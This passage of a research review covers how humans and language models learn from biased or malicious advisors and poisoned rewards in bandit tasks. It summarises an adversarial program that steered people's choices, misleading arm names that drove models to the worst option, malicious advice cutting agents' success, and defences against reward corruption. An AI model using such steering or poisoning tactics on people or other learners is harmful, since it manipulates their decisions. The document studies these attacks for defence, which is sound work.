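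Participants also seem to have judged individual reports by their plausibility. If a machine pays 75% of the time and a source tells the truth 75% of the time, a reward reported by that source is true nine times out of ten, whereas a reported failure is as likely to be false as true. Vidal-Perez and colleagues calculated such probabilities from the machines' real payout rates, which participants did not know, and found that participants gave extra weight to reports that were more likely to be true. Experience with a machine that pays often may therefore protect a learner from false reports of failure. Learners lack this protection early on, because good and bad reports from the same source are equally credible to someone who has no idea how often the machine pays.

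In *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, the sources lied at random and had no goals, so their reports were equivalent to noisy feedback labelled as coming from people. Participants also never saw a true result that a source could try to explain away. The study is therefore good evidence of how people weigh doubtful reports, but only indirect evidence of how they respond to an advisor who disputes the meaning of a win they saw themselves.

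### Sources that lean one way

An advisor with a preferred arm errs in a constant direction, so a learner that knows the direction and size of the error can subtract it and lose nothing. In the preprint *Biased Misinformation Distorts Beliefs*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran tested whether people do this. Their 200 participants ran an imaginary art gallery and repeatedly chose which of two paintings to sell. Each painting's average price was between $17 and $29. Art agencies estimated each sale price. On average, some agencies' estimates were $3 too high, some were $3 too low and some were accurate, and all were equally noisy.

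Nobody told participants which agency was which. For 24 sales they saw the true price followed by an agency's estimate, so they could work out the bias. For the next 48 sales, with new paintings, they saw only the estimates. Participants went through this procedure six times in all, with two new agencies each time.

After the first and second stages, 188 of the participants classified the agencies. They correctly identified biased agencies about 70% of the time and accurate ones 62% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They also corrected the estimates in the right direction, but by less than the $3 needed. In the model that best fitted their choices, they took $1.90 off the high estimates and added $0.95 to the low ones, relative to an accurate agency. The difference between these two corrections was not statistically significant.

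The remaining errors are large for this task. If a high-estimating agency judged every sale of one painting and a low-estimating agency judged every sale of an identical one, the first painting would seem worth $1.10 too much and the second $2.05 too little. This $3.15 gap is slightly larger than the $3 step between quality levels, so the choice of agency could make a painting seem a level better or worse.

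Participants' learning rates were about the same for all three kinds of agency, so they did not simply pay less attention to the biased ones. Participants who were better at telling the agencies apart also corrected more fully for bias, though the correlation was modest (0.29).

After the stage without true prices, participants tended to think that an accurate agency leaned in the opposite direction to its biased partner. This shifted the odds of their classifications by a factor of about 2.5. There was no clear sign of this effect after the first stage, when participants could compare the estimates with true prices. Vidal-Perez and colleagues also found that participants who misjudged the accurate agencies in this way tended to correct their estimates accordingly.

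A gambler who hears from both a hostile advisor and an honest friend may wrongly discount the friend's reports. If the advisor always disparages the risky arm, the friend's accurate reports about it may seem too enthusiastic by comparison. The advisor would then do damage even after the gambler had recognised the advisor's bias.

Checking advisors also took effort away from learning about the options. Participants chose the better painting 6.5 percentage points less often in the first stage, although it was the only stage in which they could see the true prices. They seem to have spent those early sales studying the agencies. They learned about the paintings faster as the first stage went on, as one would expect if they had less and less to find out about the agencies.

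The agencies' estimates were biased by a constant amount, and the bias came innocently from their past experience with cheap or expensive art. People may correct more for a bias they consider malicious, or less for one that varies. Attributing a result to luck also gives them no dollar amount to subtract.

### An opponent that decides when the arms pay

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a program to steer people towards one of two squares on a screen. In each round, participants chose a square and saw a smiling face if it paid or a sad face if it didn't. Before every choice, the program set which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, so it could not steer people by giving one square more rewards.

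A program of this kind needs far more practice than human volunteers can provide. Dezfouli and colleagues therefore built it in two steps:

1. They took the choices of 484 people from an earlier experiment and fitted a recurrent neural network to them. This is a model with an internal memory, which it updates after each choice and result. Dezfouli and colleagues trained it to predict the next choice.
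2. They let the adversary play against this model many times. The adversary saw the model's internal memory, the round number and how many rewards it had already assigned, and it scored a point whenever the model chose the target square.

In the experiment, the fitted model received each new participant's choices and results as input, and the adversary used the model's memory to choose the next rewards. The 157 participants chose the target square 70% of the time on average, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal numbers of rewards. The adversary reached 76.4% against the fitted model itself.

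Dezfouli and colleagues examined simulated games to find out how the adversary steered choices toward the target square. The adversary began by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once the simulated player had settled there, it used up the other square's rewards in rounds when the player was unlikely to choose that square and so would not see them. It rewarded the target only occasionally, which saved rewards for later, but did so more often for a short while if the player strayed. If a player tended to try the other square once and then come back, the adversary placed a reward on that square just after the player had left it.

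The adversary thus depended on bandit feedback, which hid most of the other square's rewards from the learner. An advisor who attributes wins to luck cannot hide rewards, but can try to persuade the learner to give less weight to wins already seen.

The 70% figure measures how far the adversary steered people, but it is a poor measure of how much they lost. Someone who chose the same square in every round would collect exactly 25 rewards, whichever square it was. By contrast, the risky and safe arms have different win rates, so steering a gambler from one to the other always causes some loss.

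The adversary's success depended heavily on knowledge of the learner. Dezfouli and colleagues found that an adversary trained against a simple learning algorithm made that algorithm choose the target 73.4% of the time, but made the model of human choice do so only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained on human choices made the algorithm choose the target 55.2% of the time. An attacker who has many rounds and can freely give false rewards can mislead almost any competent learner without knowing its learning rule, but a general-purpose attack achieved little in a short game with a fixed budget of real rewards.

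In another of their experiments, participants invested money with the adversary over ten rounds. In each round the investor had 20 units, the amount invested tripled in value, and the adversary chose how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings returned a large share at first, then sharply less, and nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that made random repayments. An expert who tells the truth to regain influence and then lies uses the same approach, which worked on the participants here. When the adversary was instead trained to even out the two players' earnings, it produced a fairer division than random repayments did.

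In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues studied how such an adversary changes people's behaviour. The 2026 listings of ICML, a machine learning conference, include the work twice under the same title but with different abstracts, and neither entry shows whether it belongs to the main conference or a workshop. The work covers a two-armed bandit and a second task in which people must respond to some signals and not to others. Dezfouli and colleagues used the same two tasks, so this is probably a reanalysis of their data, though neither abstract mentions a dataset.

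George and colleagues also fitted much smaller networks, with four internal units, and calculated where each network's preference settles when the same choice and result keep recurring. When one of the arms repeatedly gave no reward, this resting point moved from −0.24 to +1.11 under the adversary. If these are log-odds, as the units elsewhere in the abstract suggest, the probability of one of the two choices rose from 44% to 75%. They report no significant change in the resting points after rewards. This suggests that the adversary altered how people respond to failure, which fits its tactic of rewarding the target only occasionally, because someone used to gaps between rewards has less reason to switch after a loss.

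George and colleagues write in one abstract that the adversary reshapes the entire pattern of responses, and in the other that it changes only specific parts. The unchanged response to rewards supports the narrower claim. They also report that a person's behaviour beforehand predicts how easily the adversary can steer them, with a correlation of −0.60, and that the 36% who resisted had been close to indifferent between the options at the start. This result is promising, but other researchers still need to test it on new participants.

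### The combination that is missing

None of these experiments measured how often people return to an arm after a deceptive advisor dismisses their real early wins on it as luck. Tardiff and colleagues gave participants a false statement and honest results, but the statement came first and praised an option. In the studies by Vidal-Perez and colleagues, sources misreported or misjudged results but had no interest in what participants chose. In the work by Dorfman and colleagues, people discounted wins because of an outside cause that really existed. Barron and Fries had self-interested advisors reinterpret a record, but their investors only made forecasts and never had to choose an option to learn about it.

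The findings also cannot simply be combined into one causal chain. If a false instruction mainly affects choice, for example, people might avoid the risky arm without lowering their estimate of it, and an experiment that measured only their estimates would miss the harm. A full test would have to record both choices and estimates, and run long enough for people to return to the arm.

Such an experiment would also need a comparison group without an advisor, because people abandon good arms even without bad advice. Among greedy learners that start with three wins on the risky arm, about 20% eventually leave it without advice, and about 67% leave it if they believe the advisor and erase those wins. If half the participants believed the advisor, about 43% would leave. The standard sample-size formula gives about 58 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If only one in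 five believed the advisor, the study would need about 325 per group. These numbers are only a rough guide because people are not greedy learners, but the smaller study would need fewer participants than most of the experiments researchers have already run.

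## Language models as the advised learner

A language model can be the learner in a bandit problem as well as the advisor, the role of the sycophantic chatbots that Batista and Griffiths studied. In each round, a program writes out the task and the results so far, the model replies with the name of an arm, and the program plays that arm and adds the result to the text. The model's parameters do not change during the game, so it can learn about the arms only from this text. *TextBandit* (2025), a set of test games with two to five arms, reports a win with the sentence "You earned a token". If an advisor said the win was luck, that remark would be added to the same text, right after the result.

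UCB has no input for an advisor's remark, so someone would first have to turn it into a number, such as a discount weight. A language model does this conversion itself, if at all, and nobody sees the weight. The program can prevent the advisor from affecting the arithmetic by giving the model each arm's number of trials and average reward, but the model still reads the remark alongside these figures and may give the figures less weight. An attacker could also falsify the rewards before the model sees them. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) trains a model to withstand this attack.

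### Misleading words in the task

Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, tested how far words alone can steer a model by changing only the names of the arms. Three arms paid 75, 50 and 25. In one version their names were random strings, and in another they were "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", in the right order. A third version swapped the top and bottom names, so that the best arm was called "Lowest". The rewards in the comparison below had no noise, so a single trial of each arm would have revealed the best one. The figures are regret as a share of the most a learner could lose, averaged over ten runs:

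| Model | Random names | Correct ranks | Swapped ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

UCB, which does not use the names, had a regret of 0.15. In the clothing-recommendation version of the game, OLMo's regret with swapped ranks was 1.00, so it chose the worst arm in almost every round. Misleading names affected Gemini much less, but its regret still reached 0.56 in the clothing version when the names were misleading descriptions instead of ranks.

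The swapped names make a good arm look bad and a bad one look good, so they resemble the gambler's advisor more closely than the false instruction in Tardiff and colleagues' experiment does. As the hot stove argument predicts, a model that avoids the arm called "Lowest" never observes that arm's rewards. Like the false instruction, though, the names come before any results.

The names had much less influence when all the rewards were negative, even though the gaps between the arms' rewards were the same. Austin and colleagues suggest that models compare a reward with the scale they expect. A model would then keep choosing the arm called "Highest" after a reward of 25, but try other arms after a reward of −75.

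The wording of the goal also affects exploration. In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) had models play games with three and five arms. They told the models to maximise their reward either by "pulling the arm with the highest probability of success" or by "finding out which arm" had the highest probability. The second wording led to significantly better exploration, while models given the first often settled early on a worse arm. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5, all now several generations old. If newer models are as sensitive to wording, an advisor might reduce exploration by rewording the goal, without changing the model's estimate of any arm.

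### Exploration after training

Training on bandit games makes language models better players on average, but it can make them greedier. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained two small models, Qwen 2.5 3B and 7B. One version of each model learned from worked examples of UCB's calculations. The others learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model plays many games and training reinforces the choices that score well. Depending on the version, the score was the reward from the game, the true quality of the chosen arm, or a point for each choice that matched UCB's.

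Chen and colleagues then had each version play 64 games with five arms and 300 rounds. Average regret can hide an occasional disaster, so they also counted suffix failures. A game has a suffix failure at round $t$ if the learner never chooses the best arm from that round to the end. This measures abandonment, though it also counts games in which the learner never tried the best arm at all. These are the results for the 7B model in games like those it had trained on:

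| Learner | Rounds on the best arm | Suffix failures at round 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 71.7% | 25.0% |
| UCB | 80.6% | 4.7% |
| Qwen before bandit training | 63.1% | 0% |
| Trained on worked examples | 81.3% | 6.2% |
| Scored by game reward | 79.8% | 4.7% |
| Scored by true quality of the arm | 81.1% | 6.2% |
| Scored by matching UCB | 85.7% | 9.4% |

The version that matched UCB chose the best arm most often, but it also had the most suffix failures of any language model. It had them in six games (9.4%) and UCB in three, so that difference could be chance. The difference between the trained and untrained models is better supported, because all four trained versions had suffix failures and the untrained model had none.

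The model's written reasoning gives a clue to what went wrong. In 98% of cases, the version scored by matching UCB cited a formula close to

$$\hat\mu_t(a)+C\sqrt{\frac{\log(n_t(a)+1)}{n_t(a)}}.$$

In UCB, the round number $t$ is inside the logarithm, so an arm's bonus keeps growing even when the arm isn't chosen. The bonus in the model's formula depends only on the arm's own trials, so it stops growing once the model stops choosing that arm. Suppose a learner records its first three wins on the risky arm as losses, and $C$ is 0.5, the value Chen and colleagues used for UCB. Under both formulas, the learner then switches to the safe arm. It returns to the risky arm in round 21 under UCB, but never under the model's formula.

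The model made arithmetic errors in applying its own formula, and when it departed from the formula, it chose the arm with the highest average reward more than 86% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the training signal. Late in a game, UCB nearly always chooses the arm with the highest average, so a model can match most of UCB's choices without learning when to explore.

Models without bandit training do not always explore well either. In *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026), Llama-3.1 8B played games of 500 rounds. With ordinary settings for the randomness of its output, 85% to 90% of games ended without the model choosing the best arm at any point in the second half, compared with 47% for a greedy algorithm. At the two lowest settings, this happened in 90% of games and the model chose the best arm in exactly 10% of all rounds, as one would expect if it picked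 an arm at the start and never switched. The model failed to try the best arm, so an advisor would have had no early wins from that arm to explain away. Chen and colleagues used different tasks and prompts, so the contrast with the untrained Qwen model may not come from the models alone.

### Choosing a partner

When several language models work on a task together, each has to find out which of the others to consult. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) turned this into a bandit problem in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, with two partners that answered simple arithmetic questions correctly 60% and 50% of the time. These are the win rates of the risky and safe arms, but here the learner knew neither. In each of 50 rounds, the model saw both partners' records and chose one to answer the next question. The prompt included a reminder that a partner with few attempts might be underexplored.

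Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each tended to choose the same partner in nearly all 50 rounds, often the worse one. UCB also came to favour one partner, but it tested both first and usually settled on the better one. The models showed the same pattern when the two partners were equally good. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two models, though still much less than UCB.

Choi and colleagues then gave Qwen more help in a version of the task where the partners were right 60% and 40% of the time. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen chose the worse partner in most of the last ten rounds in 50% of runs, no better than if it had picked a partner by coin toss and stayed. Adding the UCB formula to the prompt lowered this figure to 23%. Giving Qwen the calculated UCB scores lowered it to zero, so the model could follow a good exploration rule when it didn't have to do the arithmetic.

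Larger teams showed the same early commitment. In one test, GPT-5 worked with three weaker models on difficult science questions and consulted Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions. In another, ten copies of Qwen held different passages, and the copy with the useful ones varied from question to question. Models told to balance exploration and exploitation did worse than choosing partners at random. A bandit algorithm that chose partners for them using an uncertainty bonus like UCB's did much better.

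A hostile partner could exploit early commitment by giving good answers at first, as the malicious expert does to regain weight. Choi and colleagues did not test this, since none of their partners tried to deceive.

Other players' honest results may not help a language model that has settled on the wrong arm. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026), groups of ten learners played a bandit with 25 arms for 100 rounds. A version of UCB that could also learn from other players' results benefited from them, but Qwen3-14B, Ministral-3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B did not. In a group, GPT-OSS-20B earned about half as much reward per token (a unit of text) as it did alone. Copying bad arms was not the cause. A friend who keeps playing the risky arm may therefore help a language model less than the theory suggests.

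### How far opposing advice moves a model

The exploration studies had no advisor, and the best measurements of how a model weighs advice come from a task that is not a bandit problem. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked a model which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then told it what a second language model had answered and how often that model was right, from 50% to 100%. The researchers invented this second model, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer.

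The researchers mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, which answered 2,000 questions under every combination of conditions. They calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two possible replies, after adjusting those probabilities to match how often it was right. They could also delete its first answer from the conversation before the advice arrived, which is impossible with a human participant.

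An ideal Bayesian observer provides the standard. If the model's confidence in its first answer is $p$ and an advisor with accuracy $a$ disagrees, the confidence should become

$$p'=\frac{p\,(1-a)}{p\,(1-a)+(1-p)\,a}.$$

If initial confidence is $p=0.75$ and the advice is correct with probability $a=0.7$, confidence should fall to 0.56 after opposing advice and rise to 0.88 after supporting advice. With its first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should have after opposing advice, and 1.095 times as far after supporting advice. In this example, those ratios would put confidence at 0.27 after opposing advice and 0.89 after supporting advice.

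Advice from a hostile advisor and an equally reliable friend would then not cancel out. Ideally, the friend's support would bring confidence back from 0.56 to 0.75. With Gemma's average ratios, confidence would end at about 0.48. This is only an illustration, because the experiment gave one piece of advice per question.

Gemma even reacted to advice that was no better than a guess. When an advisor with 50% accuracy disagreed, Gemma changed its answer more often than not unless its initial confidence was above 0.77. That threshold rose to 0.92 for advisors with 60% accuracy and 0.96 for those with 70%. People made a similar mistake in the experiment by Vidal-Perez and colleagues.

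Gemma switched answers after opposing advice in 39% of cases when it could see its first answer, compared with 85% when the answer was hidden. Seeing the answer raised Gemma's confidence in it, even without new information. After subtracting that boost, Kumaran and colleagues found that opposing advice still had twice the effect it should have had. The boost more than offset this overreaction, leaving Gemma slightly too confident in its first answer. Seeing the answer no longer reduced switching when the researchers attributed it to a different model.

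GPT-4o also tended to keep its earlier answers when they were visible, and it overweighted opposing advice. The preview version of OpenAI's o1 also tended to keep its visible answers, but the researchers couldn't check whether it overweighted opposing advice because they had no access to the necessary probabilities. DeepSeek 7B did not follow the advice at all. The 2.58 figure therefore applies only to one small model on one kind of question.

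### Malicious advice to newer models

Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested six more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The models had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, choose the best offer in an online marketplace that contained a scam, or pick the code change that repaired a security flaw. The advisor, GPT-5, had the correct answer and was instructed either to help the model or to steer it away from that answer.

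Without advice, the models succeeded about 71% of the time. Malicious advice lowered this by 41 percentage points on average, and helpful advice raised it by 20. Because the models could lose 71 points but gain only 29, helpful advice had the larger effect relative to the largest possible change. These averages therefore do not show the imbalance that Kumaran and colleagues measured. The effects varied widely between types of task. Opus 4.8 lost 75 points on the website tasks, of which there were only four, and 10 points on the code tasks.

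The models could often tell good advice from bad. When the researchers asked them to rate the advised action from −1 to 1, the average rating was negative for malicious advice and positive for helpful advice. Asking for a rating may have made the models more careful. A model that can recognise bad advice may still follow it, as people do in Tardiff and colleagues' preferred account, where they know an arm's value but choose against it.

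### From a lucky win to an abandoned arm

From the two kinds of evidence together, one might predict that a language model would overreact if told its early win was luck, leaving the risky arm and never going back because it tends to settle early.

Kumaran and colleagues measured the overreaction with an advisor who contradicted the model's answer and had a stated accuracy. An advisor who calls a win luck contradicts no answer and usually gives no accuracy. If a model treated both kinds of advice alike, early wins would give it little protection against the advice. After one win, the probability that the risky arm beats the safe one is 0.75, just below the level at which Gemma resisted an advisor who was guessing. After three wins it is 0.94, enough to resist an advisor who is right 60% of the time but not one who is right 70% of the time. These thresholds were measured with the model's first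 answer hidden, whereas a bandit player normally sees its earlier choices. A model might be more likely to stay with the arm if the prompt lists those choices as its own than if it gives only totals.

There is good evidence that a lower estimate would lead to fewer trials, at least in the models that Chen and colleagues trained, which chose the arm with the highest average in 92% to 97% of rounds. But if the program calculates the averages, the same habit could defeat the advisor. The risky arm would still show a perfect record after its first win, whatever the advisor says, so a model that follows the displayed figures would keep choosing it.

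Early commitment can also help or hinder the advisor. A model that has already settled on the risky arm may ignore the comment, while one that the comment has driven away from it may not return. Chen and colleagues and Choi and colleagues measured how often models get stuck, but neither group included an advisor, so they did not test whether a comment about luck makes this more common.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run with language models. Researchers could give a model the same record twice, once with the comment and once with a neutral sentence of similar length, and compare the probabilities of its next choice. They could then continue both games for several hundred rounds and count suffix failures. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) proposes a related comparison between biased and randomised advisors, but with language models giving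 the advice and people receiving it.

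## Defences and their limits

The 66 false losses made the UCB learner miss almost 100,000 wins. They would have made little difference if the learner had kept pulling the risky arm and collected thousands of true results. Defences against false rewards therefore make the learner pull bad-looking arms more often. Those extra pulls reduce its reward even when nobody is attacking.

### Slower copies that see less corruption

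*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) starts from an algorithm that eliminates arms. The algorithm pulls all remaining arms in turn and puts a confidence interval around each arm's average reward. Once an arm's whole interval lies below another's, the algorithm permanently drops that arm. An attacker who falsifies a few early rewards can get the best arm dropped, and the algorithm then collects no more rewards from it that could reveal the mistake.

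The corruption budget $C$ limits how much the attacker can change. In each round, the budget counts the largest change to any arm's reward, even if the learner doesn't pull that arm:

$$\sum_{t}\max_a\,\bigl|\tilde r_t(a)-r_t(a)\bigr|\le C.$$

Here $r_t(a)$ is the true reward and $\tilde r_t(a)$ is the altered one. The attacker knows the probability that the learner will choose each arm, but must decide how to change the rewards before the learner draws an arm.

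A learner that knows $C$ can simply widen its intervals. A total change of $C$ moves the average of $n$ rewards by at most $C/n$, so the learner uses the half-width

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2KT/\delta)}{n}}+\frac Cn.$$

With two arms, a million rounds and $\delta=0.05$, a learner with typical results separates the risky arm from the safe one after about 7,300 pulls of each if $C$ is zero. If the learner allows for $C=66$ and the attacker turns 66 wins into losses, it needs about 10,900 pulls of each. The learner then loses about 1,090 wins in all, while UCB loses almost 100,000.

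The corruption budget $C$ is usually unknown, so Lykouris and colleagues run about $\log_2 T$ copies of the elimination algorithm, with slightly wider intervals than usual. In each round the learner picks copy $\ell$ with probability $2^{-\ell}$, and only that copy chooses an arm and records the reward. Copy 6 is picked in about one round out of 64, so it receives on average 1/64 of the corruption. If the budget is 64, that is one unit, which its intervals are wide enough to absorb.

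The fast copies drop arms early and may drop the wrong ones. When a slower copy drops an arm, every faster copy drops it too. Suppose a fast copy has wrongly dropped the risky arm, and a slower copy later drops the safe one. The fast copy then has no arms left, so the learner plays the risky arm, which a slower copy still has.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, regret is at most of the order of

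$$\sum_{a\ne a^*}\frac{KC\ln(KT/\delta)+\ln T}{\Delta(a)}\,\ln(KT/\delta),$$

where $a^*$ is the best arm and $\Delta(a)$ is the gap between its mean and that of arm $a$. The learner doesn't need to know $C$ for this. But the budget is multiplied by the number of arms and divided by the gap, which makes the bound weak for arms that are close together. In the running example, leaving out the constant in front, it exceeds the largest possible loss over a million rounds once $C$ reaches 16.

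### Giving bad arms recourse

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, improve on this with BARBAR ("Bad Arms get Recourse"), an algorithm that never drops an arm for good. It works in epochs, each roughly four times as long as the one before. At the end of an epoch it estimates each arm's gap, $\Delta_i$, and in the next epoch pulls that arm about $\lambda/\Delta_i^2$ times, where $\lambda$ is a constant. Even an arm that seems as bad as possible gets about $\lambda$ pulls per epoch.

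The algorithm also forgets. Each epoch's estimates come only from that epoch's rewards, so a burst of false losses can distort the next epoch's choices but has little influence on later ones. An arm with a bad start gets new trials and a new record, which removes both causes of the hot stove effect. With high probability regret is at most of the order of

$$KC+\sum_{i\neq i^*}\frac{\ln T}{\Delta_i}\,\ln\!\left(\frac K\delta\ln T\right).$$

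The budget is now added to the other terms instead of multiplying them, and the gap no longer magnifies it. For $C=66$ in the running example, the expression comes to about 1,000 wins, again leaving out the constant factor.

However, the constants matter a great deal at ordinary horizons. Gupta and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1,024 times a logarithm, or about 9,000 here. With that value, BARBAR would normally still be pulling the two arms equally often after a million rounds, because it would have had too few pulls to act on a gap of 0.1. It would lose about 50,000 wins, as many as a learner that chose arms by tossing a coin. They chose the constant to make the proof work, so this is weak evidence of how a tuned version would perform.

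Neither guarantee protects a learner that permanently discounts wins. If the risky arm wins 60% of rounds and the learner counts each win as half, the corruption totals 300,000 over a million rounds. Both bounds then exceed the most the learner could lose.

Some loss is unavoidable even when the attacker's budget is small. Lykouris and colleagues consider two arms, one of which always gives a reward of 1 and the other 0. The attacker makes them look identical for the first $C$ rounds, during which the learner can only guess, so it loses $C/2$ on average. *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (2023) extends the argument to a continuous range of arms, where even a learner that knows $C$ has regret of order $C$ with probability at least one half.

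### Attackers who see the choice first

Both algorithms draw their copies or arms at random, which protects them only if the attacker has to commit before the draw. If a learner pulls the risky arm in one round out of ten, an attacker who commits first must corrupt that arm ten times on average for one false reward to reach the learner. An attacker who sees the choice needs to corrupt it only once. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) describes the distinction as a difference in how corruption is counted. Either attacker can plan a change for every arm in advance, but the count uses the largest planned change for the weaker attacker and only the change to the chosen arm for the stronger one.

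Some learners make this worse by giving rare observations extra weight. EXP4, for example, divides each observed reward by the probability of choosing that arm, so a false reward on an arm it chooses 1% of the time is multiplied by 100. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) points out that an attacker can leave most rounds uncorrupted and save its budget for these rare observations.

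An advisor who comments after each pull is stronger than one who commits beforehand, because it knows which arm the learner pulled and whether it won. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo et al., 2024) proves that such an attacker can force regret of order $KC$ on any algorithm, provided $T$ exceeds $KC$. Suppose one arm always wins, the others always lose, and the attacker turns the good arm's first $C$ wins into losses. No arm stands out until the learner has pulled the good one more than $C$ times. Because the learner doesn't know which of the $K$ arms is good, it has to pull about half of them that often, and loses about $KC/2$ wins. An attacker who commits before the pull would have to corrupt the good arm in every round, and would run out of budget after $C$ rounds.

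The learner with wider intervals still works against the stronger attacker if it knows $C$. Wang, Zuo and colleagues show that its regret is of the order of

$$\sum_{k\neq k^*}\frac{\ln T}{\Delta_k}+KC,$$

which matches the lower bound apart from constants. If the learner doesn't know $C$, their best additive guarantee is of the order of $\sqrt{KT}+KC^2$, ignoring logarithms. A budget of order $\sqrt T$, or about 1,000 in a million rounds, can then be enough to ruin the learner, whereas an attacker who commits first needs a budget proportional to $T$ against BARBAR.

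The squared term reflects a general trade-off between low regret in the absence of an attack and resistance to attack. If a learner's regret is $R$ when nobody interferes, an attacker with a budget of order $R$ can make its regret grow in proportion to $T$. For guarantees of the form $T^\alpha+C^\beta$, $\beta$ must therefore be at least $1/\alpha$. A learner cautious enough to accept regret of order $T^{3/4}$ without an attack might withstand budgets up to about 32,000 in a million rounds, but its caution would already cause about that much regret. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* shows that algorithms that make no assumptions about how rewards arise do not avoid this trade-off.

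Zuo, who found the attacks on UCB that need little manipulation, also proposed a defence, called "smoothed responses" in the paper's later title. According to Wang, Zuo and colleagues, this was the only earlier work on defending ordinary bandit learners against attackers who see the learner's choice. Its guarantee concerns the competitive ratio, which compares the learner's total reward with the best achievable total. This is a weaker aim than low regret, because a learner can earn a fixed fraction of the best total and still lose a constant amount per round.

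Another kind of attacker swaps the chosen arm for a different one but doesn't alter the reward. Liu and Lai (2020), in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, defend against this with a version of UCB that allows for the largest error $A$ swaps could cause. If the attacker makes at most $A$ swaps, regret is at most of order $\max(\ln T, A)$. In the running example the attack is weak even without a defence, because swapping in the safe arm only makes the risky arm look as good as the safe one. Liu and Lai show that an attacker generally can't steer UCB to the worst arm with only logarithmically many swaps.

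### Checking some of the rewards

A learner that can check a reward at its source doesn't have to guess the attacker's budget. In *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021), the learner can pay for a secure connection or an audit in any round to see the true reward.

The simplest method checks every reward during an initial period of exploration. Once the learner is confident which arm is best, it plays that arm for the rest of the game and ignores what it hears about the rewards. The attacker can falsify those later reports without doing any harm, because the learner no longer uses them. The expected number of checks is of the order of

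$$\sum_{i\neq i^*}\frac{\ln T}{\Delta_i^2},$$

or about 1,400 in a million rounds of the running example, before the constant. The learner then has the same order of regret as it would without an attacker, even if the attacker can change every unchecked reward. Rangi and colleagues also give a version built on UCB, which mixes checking with ordinary play, and prove that no learner can keep its regret logarithmic with a number of checks that grows more slowly than $\ln T$.

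With a fixed number of checks $N$ and an unlimited attacker, regret is at least of the order of $T\sqrt{K/N}$ on some problems, because the arms are too close for $N$ true rewards to separate them. If the attacker also has a limited budget and must commit before the learner's choice, adding $B$ checks to BARBAR limits regret to roughly the smaller of $C$ and $T/\sqrt B$, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on the number of arms. Rangi and colleagues leave open how best to use limited checks against an attacker who sees the learner's choice and has an unknown budget.

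A learner can reject impossible rewards even if it can't verify any of the rewards reported to it. Zuo's most efficient attack on UCB needs reports far below zero. Rangi and colleagues prove that when every report must lie between 0 and 1, an attacker must change UCB's rewards by a total of at least on the order of $\ln T$, instead of $\sqrt{\ln T}$. Within these limits, UCB pulls every arm a logarithmic number of times whatever rewards it sees, so no single report can keep it away from an arm.

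### Training a model on poisoned rewards

A learner can also learn a defence by training against attackers. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović train a small transformer, the kind of network that language models use, to read a record of choices and rewards and name the best arm. They then train it against 200 attackers, each of which learns to reduce the model's true rewards in one bandit problem. An attacker shifts each arm's reward by a fixed amount, and the model receives the shifted reward in 40% of rounds. The model and the attackers both adapt over 20 rounds of training.

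The test problems had five arms and lasted 500 rounds. These are the average regrets over ten runs, including a version of UCB that ignores each arm's highest and lowest rewards:

| Learner | Attackers trained against it | Random shifts | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained against attackers | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| Same model before that training | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
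| UCB | 88.1 | 38.1 | 16.0 |
| UCB without extreme rewards | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

The training cut regret under attack by more than half and added little regret when the rewards were clean. It also worked against attackers trained on other learners, with regret between 24 and 30. But random shifts hurt this model more than trained attacks did, while the opposite was true for every other learner in the table. The model seems to have learned how purposeful attackers behave, which helps less against random corruption.

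Attackers who reacted to the model's past choices raised its regret to 88. Training against such attackers lowered it to 37, but regret without an attack rose to about 21. Sasnauskas and colleagues conclude that the user must choose which kind of attack to prepare for. The method also needs training problems with known best arms. Because the model receives only numbers, the results are not evidence that a language model could learn to resist a spoken claim of luck, though one could train a model on such claims in the same way.

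### Rules for a claim of luck

To settle a dispute about whether a win was luck, the learner would have to check what caused the win instead of looking at the reward, for example by asking the workshop when it last repaired the machine. Often the learner can't check the cause, but it can still limit how much the advisor's comment affects its records.

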